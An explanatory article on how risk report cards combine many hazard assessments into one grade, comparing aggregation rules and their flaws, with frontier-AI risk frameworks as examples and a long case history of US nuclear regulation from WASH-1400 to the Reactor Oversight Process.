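# Risk report cards and aggregated risk summaries

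## How many hazard assessments become one summary

A risk report card condenses separate assessments of many hazards into a few grades, colours, stars or levels that non-specialists can read. Familiar examples are the letter grade in a restaurant window and the star rating of a new car. Governments publish summaries of the floods, pandemics and attacks their countries might face, and nuclear regulators publish colour-coded ratings for power plants. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now publish summaries of the dangers of their own products.

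A risk report card is one kind of aggregated risk summary, which is any short statement, grade or score that stands for the assessments of several hazards. An engineer's estimate of the yearly deaths to expect from all accidents at a chemical plant is another. The underlying documents are long and technical. For instance, an AI developer's system card reports the capability and safety tests of a model, and most of the people whom the model might affect will never open it. Summarizing such documents requires a few choices, and two honest teams with identical assessments can choose differently and publish opposite results.

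### Hazard, likelihood, impact and scope

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) maintains a vocabulary of disaster risk that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2017. Its entry *Hazard* defines a hazard as a "process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause" death, injury, damage or disruption. In a risk summary, the word refers more narrowly to one assessed source of harm, such as a flood, a reactor fault, or an AI model's help with biological weapons.

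Likelihood is the chance that the hazard does harm within a stated period, and impact is how much harm it does. The period matters because a 3% chance each year comes to about 26% over ten years, if the years are independent. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines risk over "a specific period of time". It also treats risk as depending on who is exposed and how vulnerable they are, so a strong earthquake under an empty desert is a serious hazard but poses negligible risk.

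Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Under UNDRR's definition, a country with good flood defences still has residual risk, so it still needs ambulances. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes residual risk from inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, and from marginal risk, the difference from a baseline. Frontier AI developers often report marginal risk, but they use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. If each new model adds only a little risk to the last one, every report of marginal risk can be reassuring while absolute risk rises. A reader therefore learns little from a grade without knowing which of these kinds of risk it measures.

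Scope is the set of hazards, systems and dates that an assessment covers, and definitions alone can determine much of it. UNDRR's definition of a hazard excludes armed conflict, which falls under humanitarian law, so a national summary that follows the definition strictly will leave out war.

### From raw assessments to a published grade

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole sequence for AI systems. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and aerospace that traces the chains of events leading to an accident and estimates how likely and how bad each one is. Its spreadsheet applies the method and produces a risk report card. The 2025 version was an alpha release in early user testing, so it is more useful for showing how such a card works than for judging its effectiveness.

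The assessors begin by choosing hazards. They go through a system's capabilities, areas of knowledge, affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) and the parts of society it affects. For each, they ask how harm could result from the system doing something very well and from doing it badly.

Next they assess each hazard by breaking it into steps. In the simplest case, the probability of harm is the product of three probabilities: that the model has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and that harm follows if the misuse occurs. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, the product is 0.03, or 3%. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and the tool keeps the highest remaining estimate.

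Raw estimates of this kind do not yet share a scale, so the tool sorts impact into six bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood into nine, from better than one in ten down to less than one in a trillion. A table known as a risk matrix then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Risk matrices have well-known flaws; for example, very different risks can land in the same cell. The tool uses bands because Wisakanto and colleagues regard exact probabilities for unprecedented events as false precision. But once hazards are sorted, two that fall near opposite ends of the same band can no longer be told apart.

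Once every hazard is on one scale, an aggregation rule combines the levels into a summary. The last step is to translate the result into words or colours, and the cutoffs chosen can determine whether two systems look different. Suppose two systems have overall scores of 1.75 and 2.0. If amber starts at 2.5, both are green and a buyer sees no difference, but if it starts at 1.9, the first is green and the second is amber.

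Statisticians faced these problems earlier, when they began to rank countries. A composite indicator is a single index compiled from several measurements, for example of a country's competitiveness or technological progress. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008) sets out ten steps for building one. The maker of a report card can easily skip some of them, such as deciding what to do about missing data, testing how much the result depends on the maker's choices, and going back to the underlying figures to see what drives the total.

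### The aggregation rules and what they assume

The rule used to combine hazard scores can change which system looks safer, even when the scores stay the same. For example, assessors might score two systems on four hazards, from 1 (low risk) to 4 (severe), giving System X 2, 2, 2, 2 and System Y 1, 1, 1, 4. Averaging the scores gives X 2.0 and Y 1.75, so Y looks safer. The worst-category rule, which uses the worst hazard's score as the overall rating, gives X a 2 and Y a 4, so X looks safer.

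| Rule | System X (2, 2, 2, 2) | System Y (1, 1, 1, 4) | Safer system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | 2.0 | 1.75 | Y |
| Averaging, if each level is ten times as bad as the one below (1, 10, 100, 1,000) | 10 | about 251 | X |
| Worst-category rule | 2 | 4 | X |
| Threshold statement, danger level set at 4 | no hazard reaches it | one hazard reaches it | X |
| Threshold statement, danger level set at 2 | four hazards reach it | one hazard reaches it | Y |

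Averaging lets a good score on one hazard make up for a bad score on another. The OECD and Commission handbook calls this compensability and illustrates it with four social and economic indicators on which high scores are good. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although life in the two countries would be very different. The handbook offers the geometric mean, which here is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, as a partial remedy. The first country then gets 2.14 and the second still gets 6.

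That remedy does not work on risk scores where high means dangerous. The geometric mean is 1.41 for Y and 2 for X, which makes Y look even safer than the ordinary average does. The remedy works only if the scale is first reversed so that high means safe. X then scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and Y scores 4, 4, 4, 1, and the geometric means are 3 and 2.83, so X ranks as safer.

Averaging also treats the labels 1 to 4 as amounts with equal steps between them, although they only show the order of the levels. On many risk scales the steps are unequal. The likelihood bands of Wisakanto and colleagues differ by factors of ten. If the levels in the example work the same way, a 4 is a thousand times as bad as a 1, and averaging the actual magnitudes makes Y about 25 times worse than X.

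The ranking also depends on the weights. If Y's severe hazard counts for more than a third of the total, instead of a quarter, Y's average rises above X's. The OECD and Commission handbook states that "weights are essentially value judgements", and that equal weights are weights too. In its example, an index of technological achievement for 23 countries, Norway ranked fifth when each country was given the weights most favourable to it, and sixteenth when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs.

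The choice of categories implicitly weights the hazards in an average. Adding four more hazards on which both systems score 1 lowers Y's average from 1.75 to 1.375, even though its severe hazard remains just as severe. A company could therefore improve its average by assessing more things that were never dangerous.

That trick doesn't work with the worst-category rule, because adding hazards can raise the overall rating but never lower it. Relabelling the levels also doesn't change which one the rule picks, as long as their order stays the same. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the rule for these reasons. Their card takes the highest level in each group of hazards, and then the highest of those, so that averaging cannot dilute the worst finding. The rule assumes that levels match across hazards, so that a 4 for cyberattacks is about as bad as a 4 for biological weapons. It also gives the same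 overall rating to a system with levels of 1, 1, 1 and 4 as to one with 4, 4, 4 and 4. A developer who brings three hazards down from 4 to 1 therefore doesn't improve the overall rating if the fourth stays at 4, and one overcautious assessor can determine the rating for the whole system.

Some schemes mix the two rules. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts a company's in-house AI agents into three tiers using scores on twelve dimensions of risk. It uses the highest score so that a bad score is not "averaged away", and the average to separate low from medium risk. An agent is low-risk if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5, and medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. If the scores are whole numbers, however, the highest score alone determines the tier, because an agent that scores 1 on every dimension also averages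 1.

Summing adds expected losses in a single unit. A flood with a 1% yearly chance of killing 500 people contributes five expected deaths a year, a heatwave with a 50% chance of killing 20 contributes ten, and the total is 15. This total has a plain meaning, unlike any average of scores. The assessor needs real probabilities and a common unit, and has to accept that a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance count equally when probability times loss is the same for both. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that all AI risks can be summed this way, because economic loss from cyberattacks, deaths from a weapon, erosion of trust and discrimination may have no common unit. Summing also assumes that harms do not make each other worse. The handbook cites laboratory work in which four air pollutants together did substantially more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects.

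A threshold statement reports whether a defined danger level has been reached, without giving an overall score. According to Ziosi and colleagues, frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk, so the likelihood and size of the harm may never be reported. The approach avoids trading one hazard off against another, but it depends entirely on where the threshold is set and whether the tests would detect a crossing. A model just below the threshold gets the same report as one far below it, so a safety margin matters, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

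Instead of using arithmetic, a panel of experts can read the evidence and decide on a level, taking account of things that no formula includes. However, outsiders cannot inspect the panel's rule, and a different panel might apply another one. Structured methods reduce this problem. One is the Delphi study, in which experts answer, see the group's answers and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for probability and severity over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated each risk separately, so somebody still has to combine the 24 results.

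*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses Monte Carlo simulation to combine expert estimates into an overall risk. Experts estimate the separate factors of an attack, such as its chance of success at each stage and the damage it would do, and give ranges to show how unsure they are. The simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the outcome each time. The result is a distribution over the overall risk that shows the experts' uncertainty.

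None of these rules is simply correct. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can have every property one would reasonably want, and the OECD and Commission handbook concludes that no aggregation rule is perfect either. In the handbook's example, four countries are ranked on 21 indicators. Country *a* comes first on eight indicators, more than any rival, and last on the other 13. If the country with the most first places wins, *a* wins. If a first place earns three points, a second two, a third one and a last place none, *a* gets 24 points and country *b* gets 44.

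### Four low ratings and their total

So far the hazards have been separate rows in a table, but a board or regulator often wants to know the overall chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a system has four hazards, each with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe during the period in question. Assessors might reasonably call each one "low".

If the four catastrophes always occur together, the chance of at least one is 3%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.97⁴, about 11.5%. If they are mutually exclusive, so that one rules out the others, it is 12%. In general, the chance of at least one event is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum of them all. Where it falls between those limits depends on how the hazards are related, which the four ratings don't show.

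The range of possible totals widens as the number of hazards grows. Ten hazards at 3% give a total anywhere from 3% to 30%, or about 26% if they are independent. Rating hazards in bands widens the range further. If "low" covers everything from 1% to 10%, four low ratings could mean a total anywhere from 1% to 40%. The worst-category rule and averaging would both report "low" in all of these cases.

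The 3% chance of catastrophe is lower, but it comes with a higher death toll. If each of the four catastrophes would kill 1,000 people and the deaths add up, expected deaths are 120 however the hazards are related, so a summary that adds up expected deaths is the same in every case. A government planning hospital beds would want to know whether it faces a 3% chance of 4,000 deaths, because the hazards always strike together, or a 12% chance of 1,000, because they are mutually exclusive.

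Real hazards are often related. UNDRR's definition of multi-hazard includes events that occur "simultaneously, cascadingly or cumulatively over time". A shared safeguard also links hazards, because if one filter is all that stops four kinds of misuse, its failure exposes all four at once. The true total can exceed even 12% if two events that would each have been tolerable combine into a catastrophe, which is in effect a fifth hazard that nobody assessed. In the more thorough versions of the procedure in Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors search for such pairs and enter each as a new scenario.

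### What drops out on the way

The most obvious loss is the identity of the hazard behind the grade. An overall 4 for system Y doesn't show its developer where to spend money, and an overall 1.75 doesn't even show that there is a problem. According to the OECD and Commission handbook, composite indicators can disguise serious failings and make it harder to find the remedy. Wisakanto and colleagues object to any single figure for a whole AI system on similar grounds, yet their card still includes one, the maximum over everything. They add a row for each group of hazards and a chart of six kinds of societal damage, from failing infrastructure to the breakdown of governance, and they want readers to consult the full record as well.

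Summaries tend to lose uncertainty next. Ten experts who all say 3% and ten experts whose answers range from 0.01% to 30% can produce the same median, and so the same colour. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare unlike domains or divide a budget. Summaries also lose information about the quality of the evidence. A score of 2 based on a year of controlled experiments looks the same as a 2 based on one afternoon of testing, and agreement among experts does not help if they all relied on the same weak test.

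A summary omits any hazard that nobody assessed. *Dark Speculation* (2025) holds that this is the central limit of current analysis of frontier AI, because analysts have not anticipated many of the catastrophes to which they would need to assign probabilities. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each before anyone computes a summary statistic. This would add hazards to the list but would not complete it. An incomplete list most affects the worst-category rule, which is meant to report the worst risk but can report only the worst that someone thought to include. Averages and sums also omit unassessed hazards, though the omission is less obvious.

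A grade for residual risk also doesn't show how much the grade depends on safeguards. One AI model may be rated "low" for biological weapons because it contains little knowledge of biology. Another may contain a great deal and be rated "low" because a filter blocks dangerous requests. If thieves copied both models and ran them without filters, the second would be far more dangerous than its grade suggests, while the first would be no more dangerous than before. Adding a second column for inherent risk would show this difference.

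A total doesn't show who bears the risk. Fifteen expected deaths a year could be spread across a country or concentrated in one valley below a dam, among people who get none of the electricity. This matters more when rules allow trade-offs. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from established risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which an added risk may be acceptable if an equal or larger reduction has been achieved elsewhere. The people near the new risk don't benefit from that reduction.

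Finally, grades become outdated as developers update AI models, attackers learn, and safeguards change. A card can easily show readers which system and date a grade applies to. The card in Wisakanto and colleagues lists the assessment date, the system's name and version, the composition of the team, the access the team had, and the assumptions it made about the system.

### Whether to summarise at all

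One argument for summarising is that readers have limited attention. Charles et al. (2022), in *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*, quote the OECD's view that people value composite indicators for turning large amounts of information into "easily understood formats for a general audience". The OECD and Commission handbook adds that a composite is easier to interpret than many separate indicators, lets people follow progress over time, and helps the public hold governments to account. Supporters also make the political argument that newspapers report a single overall result, which brings it to ministers' attention.

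Summaries can also trigger action. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours, a figure that Ziosi and colleagues cite as typical of mature safety regulation. Engineers can test a design against that limit and regulators can reject a design that does not meet it, which they could not do with a long list of findings that set no limit.

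Opponents of aggregation would stop at a good set of indicators. According to the handbook, their main objection is that the weights are arbitrary. They can also argue that a single figure invites simplistic conclusions, and that whoever controls the weights can steer the result towards a policy they already favour. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) compares a summary score for an AI system to a course grade based on all of a student's assignments and tests, and warns that in the worst case such a score hides critical information. A student who fails one test and does excellently on three others may well deserve a good grade, but a reactor with one failed safety system may not be fit to run, even if its other three are excellent.

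According to the handbook, the lack of an objective way to set weights does not invalidate a composite, provided that the whole process is open and the builder tests how different choices change the result. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) follows that advice for AI models by letting users change the aggregation and trace each rating back to the tests behind it. This works well for people who use the controls, but report cards exist largely for people who will not, and they will see only the result of the default rule.

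A company that publishes no summary still aggregates its hazard assessments. It must weigh many hazards in a single decision about whether to release a model, so its managers combine the assessments somehow, if only in their heads. Ziosi and colleagues find that the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers concentrate on accepting or rejecting individual risks, and often leave the criteria for the overall judgement implicit or omit them. The decision then still depends on the arbitrary weights that critics complain about, but outsiders cannot see them.

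Ziosi and colleagues list the faithful presentation of AI risk estimates as an open problem. One AI risk may come from a family of interacting scenarios, none of them dominant, so even a single row of a report card may summarize scenarios that do not reduce neatly to one level. Ziosi and colleagues fear "premature closure around simplified risk scores", where people end a discussion because they have a score, even though the evidence has not settled the matter. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, a question on which systems X and Y differ.

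## US nuclear regulation: a withdrawn summary and a colour-coded rating

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted for AI systems, was first fully tried on American nuclear reactors in the 1970s. Engineers added up the risk from thousands of possible accidents and published a short summary for the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) praised the work in 1975. In 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the summary but kept most of the method. Since 2000 the NRC has rated every operating plant by colour, using a rule that counts bad findings and never averages them.

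### One curve from thousands of accidents

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate how likely a serious reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. His team of about 60 people took three years, and by the time they finished, Congress had replaced the AEC as regulator with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC published their report in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its number, WASH-1400.

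No American commercial reactor of the type the team studied had ever melted its fuel, so they had no such accidents to count. They started from smaller failures for which they had some data, such as pumps that don't start and valves that stick, and used two kinds of diagram to combine them. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safety system to the combinations of broken parts, operator errors and maintenance errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees.

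Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling has two pumps, each of which fails to start one time in ten. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 100, and a pipe break without emergency cooling happens once in 100,000 years. But if both pumps draw power from a panel that fails one time in 50, cooling fails about three times in 100, and the estimated frequency triples. Engineers call the loss of both pumps from a shared fault a common-cause failure, and an analyst who overlooks the panel underestimates the risk.

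Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of the accident sequences that ended in melted fuel. They estimated that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980. They then estimated deaths using 140,000 combinations of radioactive release size, weather and population.

The output was a curve showing the chance of an accident causing at least a given number of deaths. For one plant in one year, the chance of ten or more early deaths was 1 in 3 million. The chance of 100 or more was 1 in 10 million, and of 1,000 or more, 1 in 100 million. The worst case in the study was 3,300 early deaths, with a chance of about 1 in a billion. The curve shows rare disasters separately from frequent small accidents, whereas a single figure for expected deaths combines them.

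### Reactors, lightning and meteors

The executive summary ran to 12 pages. Its charts compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from air crashes, fires, dam failures, hurricanes and other dangers, which were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. A table gave an individual's yearly chance of death as 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 100,000 from air travel, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from reactor accidents. The chance that an accident at one of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people was one in a million a year, about the same as the chance that a meteor would kill that many in an American population centre. The team declined to say whether the risk was acceptable, but called it "comparatively small".

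These charts covered only early deaths, within about a year of the accident. The team said it had no figures for delayed deaths from fires or dam failures, so early deaths were the only fair comparison. But radiation can also kill years later, by causing cancer. Another table in the summary describes an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year that would cause about 170 extra cancers a year among 10 million exposed people, or about 5,000 in total if that rate held for 30 years. The early-death curve shows fewer than ten deaths for an accident of about that likelihood. The team noted that the extra cancers would be hard to detect among the 17,000 that such a population would normally have each year.

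Small notes under the charts gave the uncertainty as a factor of five either way on the probabilities and a factor of four on the number of deaths.

Wellock (2021), the NRC's historian, traces the comparisons to the AEC's politics in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, saw the study as useful for public relations and added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones. The AEC wanted to overcome the embarrassment of a 1957 study that had estimated 3,400 deaths from a bad accident without giving a firm probability. An unpublished update in 1965 had raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000. Rasmussen had told the AEC at the outset to expect "a significant lack of precision in our final result". Wellock finds that Ramey's section became the executive summary, which compared well-measured risks such as air crashes with very uncertain ones.

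The analysis was less reassuring than its summary. Before the study, people in the AEC commonly thought a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The 1974 draft put the chance at one in 17,000, roughly 60 times as likely. It also found that the main causes were small pipe leaks, human error and common-cause failures, while regulators had been concentrating on large pipe breaks. The published summary gave the core-melt figure on page 8, well after the comparison with lightning.

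### The Lewis review and the withdrawal

Critics attacked the calculations and the summary, and Congressman Morris Udall asked the NRC for a review. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Udall said people had used the study to help pass the Price-Anderson law, which caps what nuclear companies pay after an accident. He thought they were treating the study as a much stronger assurance of safety than it was.

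The NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more, and faster. They credited Rasmussen's team with mapping how accidents unfold and showing which kinds matter most. They wrote that the study, despite its faults, was "the most complete single picture of accident probabilities" then available.

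The reviewers were much more critical of the numbers. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. The team had given operators too little credit for improvising during an accident, which made the estimate too high, and had perhaps underestimated common-cause failures, which made it too low. But the reviewers were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They found the data sparse and some of the statistical methods wrong, and they did not believe the claim that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

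One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, which at 95% confidence rules out only rates above about one melt per 100 reactor-years. Rasmussen's estimate was 200 times lower. Only calculation supported the lower figure, and the reviewers often could not follow the calculations through a report nearly a foot thick.

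Lewis and colleagues separately criticised the executive summary as a poor description of the report. It was by far the part that the public and policymakers read most. It did not convey the full consequences of an accident or the uncertainty of the probabilities, and it had "a generally soothing tone". Lewis and colleagues would have preferred the NRC to publish any comparison with other risks as a separate document.

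NRC staff then struggled to agree on what the Lewis report had said. At a briefing in December 1978, a staff member reported that colleagues had read their existing views into it. Earlier NRC correspondence had called the executive summary a fair and accurate account of the study in lay terms, and he said the reviewers' comment had "a different tone". Commissioner John Ahearne objected that the difference was not one of tone, since Lewis had said outright that the executive summary was not a summary of the study.

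On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the findings. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary". The commissioners also said they no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Anyone who asked the NRC for the study would now also get the Lewis report. Staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare accident sequences or designs if they took account of the criticisms, but they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on those probabilities.

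In effect, the commissioners kept the estimates for individual accident sequences but gave up the overall risk figure. An error shared by all the estimates, such as failure rates that are all double their true values, largely cancels when an engineer compares two sequences, but it remains in full when someone compares the risk from reactors with the risk from lightning.

On the same television programme, Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that the industry's claim of proven safety had "essentially been demolished". John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, said that the NRC had not withdrawn its endorsement and would be using the techniques more. Each was right about part of the statement. Lewis said that reactors were not less safe than people had thought, but that "we're not as clear" about how safe they were.

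### Three Mile Island and later estimates

Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, among the main contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving these findings too little weight in its research and regulation. In *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA*, a short history for the NRC, Wellock says the accident rescued the method, as commissions of inquiry called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered risk assessment important for licensing and deciding what to inspect.

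It is harder to settle whether the total was about right. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US utilities fund, sponsored a *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*. It concluded that the study's average figures were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supports the reviewers' main complaint. That factor is hard to reconcile with *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), which says an EPRI report had concluded that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

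Three Mile Island is evidence against the claim that the study was too pessimistic. If the true rate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in the first 400 was about 2%. If the true rate was 12 times lower, that chance was less than 0.2%. One accident proves little, though, and Rasmussen's team had analysed only two plants in detail, neither of which had the same design as Three Mile Island.

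In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a new study of severe accidents at five plants, including the two Rasmussen had studied. For Surry in Virginia, NUREG-1150 estimated about one core-damage accident in 25,000 years from faults inside the plant, close to the old average. For Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, it estimated only about one in 220,000 years from such faults, but fires added about one in 50,000, so the Lewis group had been right to doubt that fires were negligible. Rasmussen's total held up better than its reputation suggested, though his error bounds did not.

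A better analysis would not have fixed the summary, because its charts would have left out the cancers even if every probability had been correct. The report covered the long-term health effects and the surprising causes of meltdowns, so an honest summary was possible despite the flaws in the analysis.

### From scores to colours

Three Mile Island also led the NRC to start grading the companies that run nuclear plants. From 1980, under the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, boards of NRC managers reviewed each plant every year or two and scored it from 1 (best) to 3 in several areas. By the 1990s these areas were operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. Senior NRC managers also kept a "watch list" of troubled plants. The boards relied on expert judgement and had no published formula for the scores. Utilities complained that the scores were subjective, and congressional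 auditors that the NRC was slow to act on problems it knew about.

The NRC suspended the scores in 1998. In January 1999, it published a proposal for a new assessment with explicit thresholds, according to the auditors' *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*. The resulting Reactor Oversight Process began in April 2000.

The process covers seven aspects of safety, which the NRC calls cornerstones. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists them as initiating events (the faults that start accidents), mitigating systems, barrier integrity, emergency preparedness, public radiation safety, occupational radiation safety, and security. For each cornerstone, plants report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and NRC inspectors report the failings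 they find. Each indicator and failing is rated Green, White, Yellow or Red.

For failings that affect the reactor, the colour usually depends on how much the failing raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of less than one in a million is Green, up to one in 100,000 is White, up to one in 10,000 is Yellow, and anything higher is Red. A Red finding means that a single failing added at least twice the risk that Rasmussen's team had estimated for an average reactor from all causes.

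The colour depends on how long a fault lasts as well as how serious it is. Suppose a reactor has a core-damage frequency of 20 in a million a year and a broken pump doubles it. If the pump is broken for a year, the increase is 20 in a million, which is Yellow. Three months would add 5 in a million, which is White, and two weeks would add less than 1 in a million, which is Green. Often nobody knows when a standby pump stopped working. Analysts then usually assume it failed halfway between its last successful test and the discovery of the fault, and this assumption can determine the colour.

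The NRC has no such calculation for emergency planning and security findings, and it uses decision charts instead. It therefore has to assume that a White finding for a flawed evacuation plan deserves about as much attention as a White finding for a broken pump.

### One plant in the Action Matrix

The colours feed into the Action Matrix, which the NRC defines as a table that sorts plants by performance level and sets out the range of NRC actions for each level. Until May 2026 the matrix worked roughly as follows, with the seven cornerstones grouped into three broad areas: reactor safety, radiation safety and security.

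| Column | What put a plant there | What the NRC did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Licensee response | Only Green inputs | Baseline inspections, which every plant gets |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two Whites in an area | Extra inspection of the causes and the repair |
| 3. Degraded performance | Three Whites in an area, or one Yellow | Wider inspection, including whether other equipment has the same problem |
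| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstones | One Red, several Yellows, or a lasting problem from Column 3 | Large team inspection and possible orders |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer trusts the company to run the plant safely | The plant may not operate |

One of the emergency feedwater pumps at V.C. Summer, a plant in South Carolina, ran too fast and shut itself down during a test in 2025, according to *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* (Marlin, 2026), a post on a nuclear workers' forum. Inspectors found that a linkage in the pump's speed-control valve had been binding, and that the company had done no preventive maintenance on it since 2017. In July 2026 the NRC gave the problem a final rating of White, which implies that the fault added between one and ten in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. One White finding puts a plant in Column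 2 of the table, and the NRC then does an extra inspection of the causes and the repair.

If the NRC averaged the inputs, this White would have little effect on the result because of the plant's Greens. Under the matrix, Greens neither offset a White nor add to it, so a plant with 30 Green findings is in Column 1 along with a plant that has none. A Yellow would move Summer to Column 3 and a Red would move it to Column 4, whatever the other inputs were. In these respects the matrix works like the worst-category rule. It departed from that rule by letting Whites accumulate, so that three moderate problems in one area counted as much as one serious problem.

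Unlike the old scores of 1 to 3, the column is also an instruction to the NRC's own staff. Most plants perform well on this measure. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category*, reports that Summer was one of five reactors in Column 2 for 2025.

### Davis-Besse

The most serious test of the new ratings came within two years. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The corrosion had gone on for years, and the NRC had placed Davis-Besse in Column 1.

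The indicators had not detected the damage at Davis-Besse. One tracked cooling water leaks, but the plant's leak was well within the permitted rate, so the indicator stayed Green. Inspectors had seen other signs, including boric acid deposits on the lid and air filters that kept clogging. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in 2004 that the inspectors had not recognised what these signs could mean. It also found that the NRC regarded the plant's owner as a good performer, and so inspected less and asked fewer questions. This made the NRC less likely to find evidence that the good rating was wrong.

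The NRC did receive a warning from outside the ratings. After cracked nozzles were found at other plants in 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of that year. They then let the plant run until mid-February 2002.

No aggregation rule would have helped, because averaging, counting and taking the worst all give the same answer when every input is Green. Once the NRC had the facts, its scale worked as intended. The NRC rated the finding Red in 2003 and kept the plant shut until March 2004. It later estimated the chance of core damage during the year before the discovery at about six in 1,000, some 60 times the threshold for Red. The failure was in the inspections and indicators, and readers of the rating could not tell a plant without problems from one whose problems nobody had recognised.

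### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The NRC has since changed both the matrix and the inspections whose findings go into it. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to look for improvements in oversight, and an executive order in 2025 required it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". NRC staff proposed changes to the matrix in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), and the commissioners approved them in *Staff Requirements* (January 2026). The NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-022* (2026) added the new criteria to the manual on 14 May 2026.

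White ratings can no longer move a plant from Column 2 to Column 3, however many it collects. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the change is meant to match the response more closely to the significance of a White finding. One NRC commissioner backed the other changes to the matrix but voted against this one.

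Both sides have a case because the White band is wide. Three Whites of 2 in a million each add up to 6 in a million, which is still White, so the NRC would have overreacted under the old rule. Under the new rule it underreacts if each White is 9 in a million, because the total is 27 in a million, well into Yellow. The true figure can be higher than the sum if the faults overlap in time, because a broken pump matters more when the backup generator is also broken. The NRC already calculates these increases for reactor faults, so it could add them up and avoid both errors, but this would not work for security or emergency planning.

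Under the second change, White findings that a company identifies itself no longer count in the matrix, though the NRC still inspects the repair. Another NRC commissioner supported the change because it encourages companies to look for problems and fix them promptly. That is a reasonable aim, since a company that expects a worse rating for every fault it reports has a motive not to look. But readers now learn less from the column about the condition of the plant, because a broken pump is equally dangerous whoever discovers it.

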